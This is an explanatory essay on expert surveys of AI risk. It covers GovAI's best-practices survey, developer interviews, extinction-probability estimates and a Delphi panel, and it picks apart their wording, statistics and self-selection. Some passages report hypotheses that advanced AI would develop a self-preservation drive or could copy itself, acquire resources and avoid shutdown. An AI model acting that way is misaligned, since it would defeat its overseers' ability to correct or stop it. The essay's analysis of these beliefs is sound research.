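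The worst-case row uses Bishop and colleagues' formula. They proved that if an assessor states only one belief of this kind, the most pessimistic way to fill in the rest puts all the probability on two failure rates. Zhao and colleagues proved a similar result for an assessor who wants confidence in an upper limit. Using two rates is therefore a reasonable way to be cautious, as long as they aren't both fixed in advance. In the table's worst case, the higher rate is about 1 in 2,300 after 3,000 tests and 1 in 23,000 after 30,000. Because that rate falls as the tests go on, the worst-case estimate is still just above the limit of 10 when Maya's has fallen to 5.8.

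## What surveys of experts show

Researchers have surveyed safety engineers and AI experts separately and with different questions, so the two professions can only be compared indirectly. The survey of 124 safety practitioners dates from 2017, and the main surveys of AI experts since then did not include safety engineers as a comparison group. At least 80% of the safety practitioners put a high value on experience from earlier projects, while 98% of the AI experts in a 2023 survey wanted companies to assess risks before deployment. The first figure is about a source of knowledge and the second is about a policy, so they don't show which profession would ask for more tests of the same system. They also can't confirm or refute the National Academies committee's judgement that the two fields have different standards.

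### Agreement on what companies should do

The 98% comes from *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a survey from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The survey was about companies that want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. The team invited 92 experts in spring 2023, and 51 replied, 25 of them from AI companies. Respondents rated 50 statements about what these companies should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

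Nearly everyone agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous abilities and let outsiders audit their models. On average, 85% agreed with each of the 50 practices. But "risk assessment" could mean a short memo by two employees or an analysis of every hazard, like an aircraft maker's. Maya and Tom, who drew opposite conclusions from the same 3,000 clean tests, could both have answered "strongly agree".

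Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, and they call this "a feature, not a bug" because later work can turn widely supported practices into detailed rules. That is a reasonable defence of a survey meant to find common ground, but because the wording was abstract, the 98% figure can't show how much evidence the respondents would have required.

Support was weaker for some practices that would restrict companies more. Respondents gave an average rating of 1.9 to risk assessment before deployment, but 1.0 to treating internal deployment like external deployment and 0.6 to not deploying models far more capable than any existing ones. Internal deployment looks more important since the Hugging Face incident, which began in an internal test.

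People from AI companies also seemed less willing to accept some constraints. On telling a government before deploying a powerful model, they averaged 0.5 and academics 1.5. On pausing development when tests find dangerous abilities, they averaged 1.4 and everyone else 1.9. The team found no statistically significant difference on any single statement, but the survey was poorly suited to finding one. It compared groups of 25 and 13 people, and because there were 50 statements, the team corrected for the number of comparisons. Even the clearest difference had to pass a threshold of about

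$$\frac{0.05}{50} = 0.001.$$

A real disagreement of a whole point could easily fail that test, so the result doesn't show that the groups agreed.

The team reported one significant difference, which was that company employees supported the practices more strongly than academics did, with average ratings of 1.54 and 1.16. The published test statistic is 325,295, but a comparison of 25 people with 13 could not produce a value above 25 × 13 = 325, so the calculation must have treated each rating as a separate observation. Each person gave dozens of ratings that probably resembled one another, so counting them separately makes the evidence seem stronger than it is, as with repeated tests of one system.

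A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, the practice of managing all of an organisation's risks within one system. Schuett and colleagues think many of them had never heard the term, which is common in other industries. They suggest that future surveys include safety engineers and people from aviation and nuclear power.

### What evidence people collect and trust

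Downstream developers must decide for themselves how thoroughly to test what they build. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 of them, whom they found mostly through Hugging Face, and surveyed another 86 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They recruited 128 people for the survey but excluded those without relevant experience or a convincing description of a past project.

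The respondents considered nearly every safety concern important, and the eight concerns averaged between 4.21 and 4.56 on a five-point scale. They rated their practices on a different scale, from 1 (never do it) to 4 (treat it as a critical task). Testing a model's safety averaged 3.07, and collecting users' feedback about safety averaged 2.86. About 13% of respondents never collected such feedback.

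The interviews show that developers can truthfully say they test for safety while running very different tests. One developer chose a few questions at random and checked whether the model answered them safely. Another used automatic scores to select the worst answers for people to examine. Even if a model answered 30 randomly chosen questions safely, the rule of three would show only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 10, with 95% confidence. Eight of the 18 also relied on their suppliers to follow good safety practice. A supplier can't test for a use it doesn't know about, so the product's particular use may not have been tested by either the supplier or the developer.

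Gao and colleagues compared these concerns with 874 cases in the AI Incident Database. Irresponsible or unintended use appeared in 31% of the incidents but received the lowest importance score, which was still a high 4.21 out of 5. Developers may underestimate misuse, but the press may also report it more readily than other problems. Survey respondents agreed that they lacked good benchmarks and documentation. The team did not ask how many tests would be enough.

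It is also unclear whether everyone meant the same thing by "safety", because the team left the term undefined in the interviews so that developers could raise their own concerns. The paper attributes to IEC 61508 the idea that a safe system "functions correctly or fails in a predictable manner". That definition is closer to reliability than to ISO/IEC's definition of safety as freedom from intolerable risk, because a machine can injure people in a predictable way.

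AI researchers also differ on whether safety evidence should come from studies of people. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers, recruited mainly through one conference, and interviewed 17. They asked how useful various methods would be for studying four risks, including the loss of human skills and human extinction. Some methods involved people, such as testing a safeguard with users, while others did not, such as building an automated benchmark.

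Technical researchers valued the human studies less than sociotechnical researchers did, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it. The size of this difference matters. For a serious risk that already exists, the statistical model puts sociotechnical researchers' preference for human studies at 0.74 points on the usefulness scale. The figure for technical researchers is 0.32 lower, so they also preferred human studies, by 0.42 points. For a less serious risk that lies in the future, adding the model's other estimates gives

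$$0.42 - 0.38 - 0.33 = -0.29,$$

a slight preference for methods without human participants. So technical researchers did not reject evidence from people, and their view depended on the problem.

Some of their reasons were practical. Developers may update a model before researchers can finish a study of how people use it. One interviewee estimated the cost of a planned human study at $300,000, while another said a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Others objected that many human studies are badly designed. But benchmarks leave out part of the risk. A test can show that a model recommends the wrong drug dose once in 1,000 answers, but researchers would need to study nurses to find out how often nurses would notice the mistake.

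These results come from people who study AI safety and ethics, so they are weak evidence about AI developers in general. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their interview volunteers were probably already interested in human research. Their questions covered which evidence is useful, not how much is needed before deployment, so a technical researcher who prefers benchmarks might still demand a very large number of them.

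### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Surveys about AI risk produce figures that seem to contradict one another. In the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts competed with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

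Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report much higher probabilities over a much shorter period. They questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons after each round and can revise their own. Participants rated only the risks they had expertise in, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual.

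The figures are easier to compare alongside the outcomes they refer to:

| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel | Catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 2025 to 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| AI experts in the tournament | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | 0.35% (median) |
| Superforecasters | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | 0.01% (median) |
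| AI experts in the tournament | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI Impacts respondents | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of human power | No date given | 5% (median) |

The Delphi panel's figure is about 60 times the AI experts' estimate for 2030, but the two groups were judging very different events. The AI experts were estimating the chance that a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, would die. The Delphi panel counted any of several harms as a catastrophe, including a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, the collapse of democracy worldwide and a global loss of privacy.

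These thresholds aren't equally severe. American government agencies typically value preventing one death at around $10 million or more, which makes a million deaths equivalent to at least $10 trillion, or 100 times the financial threshold. The financial threshold may not even require a single disaster. Take the estimate that cybercrime already costs the world $500 billion a year. If AI raised that by 4% and an expert added up the damage over five years, the total would be

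$$0.04 \times 500 \text{ billion} \times 5 = 100 \text{ billion dollars}.$$

An expert could reasonably expect such a loss without expecting what most people would call a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after pilot tests because some damage exceeded that amount. They argue that they needed a common scale to compare such different risks. This is fair if the aim is to decide which risks deserve attention first, but the common scale makes the 10% a poor estimate of the chance of mass death.

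Means and medians can also differ greatly. If 90 out of 100 experts give a catastrophe a 1% chance and the other 10 give it 95%, the median is 1% but the mean is 10.4%. Saeri and colleagues report means, and say their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of the worst outcomes.

The answer form may have raised the figures further. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Psychologists have found that people tend to spread probability over whatever categories they are given, so somebody with no idea might put 20 points on each. The experts' answers varied with the risk, so they were not simply doing this. But the form may have made it hard to express a chance of 1 in 10,000, which might partly explain why no risk fell below 5% even when the experts assumed that companies and governments would take cost-effective precautions.

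The probabilities for the 18 risks also can't be added together to give the overall chance of a catastrophe, which depends on how correlated the risks are. If each risk had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be $1 - 0.9^{18}$, or about 85%. If all 18 catastrophes would result from the same underlying event, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for this combined probability, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

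Small changes in wording can affect answers even to questions about human extinction. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, and asked others how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI. The median answer was 5% to the first question and 10% to the second, even though the second outcome is one way for the first to happen and so can't be more likely. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

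The answers about timing were even stranger. Respondents expected an even chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but not until 2116 that every occupation could be fully automated. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the 69-year gap is hard to justify. Grace and colleagues drew attention to these effects and advised caution about the forecasts. A regulator can't use such a survey to determine whether the probability of extinction is 5% or 10%, but it does show that many AI researchers take the possibility seriously. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave an outcome that bad at least a 10% chance.

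### Why the estimates differ

Experts may disagree because they start from different ideas of what AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and found two clusters of beliefs. People who thought future AI systems would be tools without their own goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a misbehaving system. The other cluster linked concern about catastrophe with the belief that advanced systems would develop a drive to preserve themselves. The clusters group statements rather than respondents, and the links between statements could be fairly weak. The published diagram includes any significant correlation of at least 0.25, so one answer may account for as little as 6% of the variation in another.

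In the survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to work on it. Quoting only one of the figures can make the profession seem either worried or relaxed.

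Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. Only 15% of respondents with a good knowledge of the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) believed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Unfamiliarity may explain part of this gap, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. In a brief experiment in the same survey, respondents read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and their opinions barely moved. This gives little support to the idea that information changes people's minds, although a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

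The sample is also too small to say much about safety researchers as a group. Their average ratings are all multiples of one seventh (for instance, 1.29 is 9/7 and 1.57 is 11/7), which suggests that only seven people gave them. Most of these researchers had taken part in the fellowship programme that funded the study. The paper's summary also understates how many respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would seek similar means, such as staying switched on. It gives the figure as 21%, but according to the detailed results, that is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well.

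The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether a much longer discussion would reduce disagreement about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the study, which involved 22 people with opposing views and took place in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) later published it in a scientific journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Neither side moved far towards the other. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, ended with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, ended at 0.12%.

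According to Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), the sceptical and concerned participants disagreed mainly about the more distant future and about who carried the burden of proof. The sceptics generally started from the low base rate suggested by earlier technologies and wanted strong evidence before accepting a high estimate of the risk. They also thought that killing everyone would be difficult. The concerned participants compared AI to the arrival of a more capable agent, and thought the optimists had to explain why that would end well.

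With starting points this far apart, even strong evidence leaves a large gap. Suppose both sides see a test result that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. By Bayes' theorem, a sceptic who starts at 0.12% moves to about 1.2%, and a concerned participant who starts at 20% moves to about 71%. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow their disagreement of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

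The sceptics and the concerned participants were closer on the long-term future. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned participants put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement about extinction was therefore about timing and severity, and less about whether AI could ever do great harm.

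Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, and domain experts had given 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more. This is a good reason to give superforecasters' general record less weight on questions about AI capabilities. It is a weaker reason to discount their forecasts about extinction, because someone who underestimates how quickly AI will solve mathematics problems can still be right that it won't cause human extinction.

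### Who chooses to answer

All these surveys depend on volunteers, who may differ from people who ignore the invitation. Suppose 300 of 1,000 researchers are very worried about AI, and 20% of them respond to a survey but only 5% of the others do. The survey would get 60 replies from very worried researchers and 35 from the rest, so 63% of respondents would be very worried, more than twice the true share of 30%.

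The lower the response rate, the larger this problem could be. Fifty of the 92 people whom Schuett and colleagues invited supported risk assessment before deployment, so even if everyone who didn't reply opposed it, 54% of the invited group would be in favour. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. The 77% of respondents who thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks amount to roughly 85 people, or 8% of those invited, and the views of the people who didn't reply are unknown.

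A high response rate doesn't help if the original list was unrepresentative. Schuett and colleagues say their list probably favoured people they already knew. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been particularly concerned with existential risk. Shared interests might have made the experts better informed or more alarmed than other specialists, or both.

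Grace and colleagues tried to reduce self-selection by inviting authors from a broad range of conferences and telling them little about the questions in advance, so that people with strong views would have less reason to choose this survey. Field reported results separately for academics, industry and safety researchers. That prevents one profession from dominating the result, but worried academics may still have answered more often than other academics.

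Saeri and colleagues recruited experts through their own database, recommendations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. They acknowledge that volunteers may be more concerned than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. They argue, though, that only specialists know enough to distinguish 24 different risks. This argument is persuasive for ranking the risks but much less so for the percentages, because knowing a subject well doesn't make someone good at estimating probabilities. Only nine of the experts said they worked for a frontier AI company, so the study can't establish what engineers at those companies believe.

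### Which parts of a deployment decision the surveys measure

The surveys cover the four inputs to a deployment decision (base rate, realism of the tests, acceptable risk and default) very unevenly:

| Who answered | What they rated or estimated | Input it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 124 safety practitioners | Sources of knowledge, such as earlier projects | Where a base rate might come from |
| 51 AI experts, 2023 | What companies should do | Part of the default: companies should assess risks before release |
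| 86 downstream developers | Concerns, habits and missing tools | Indirectly, whether tests represent use |
| 93 AI safety and ethics researchers | Studies with and without human participants | Whether tests represent use |
| 111 AI experts, 2025 | Beliefs about future AI systems | Base rate, but without a number |
| AI Impacts respondents | Probability of extinction or loss of human power | Base rate |
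| Tournament participants | Probability of catastrophe and extinction | Base rate |
| 22 sceptical and concerned participants | Probability of catastrophe, and reasons for disagreeing | Base rate and, through the discussion, the default |
| Delphi panel | Probability of five levels of harm, and who is responsible | Base rate |

The default is easy to confuse with related questions. Most experts in the 2023 survey wanted companies to pause if tests found dangerous abilities, but we can't infer from this what they would want if the tests were inconclusive. The Delphi panel assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with AI risks to governments and the makers of general-purpose models. Someone could agree with the panel and still think that critics must show that a model is dangerous before anyone delays it.

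None of these surveys asked respondents what probability of harm they would accept. Saeri and colleagues nevertheless conclude that many systems of risk governance would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, citing two sets of American dam safety guidelines. Dam engineers set their limits mainly for deaths, and few people would tolerate a 10% chance that a dam will kill a million people. However, the Delphi panel's 10% also includes purely financial losses.
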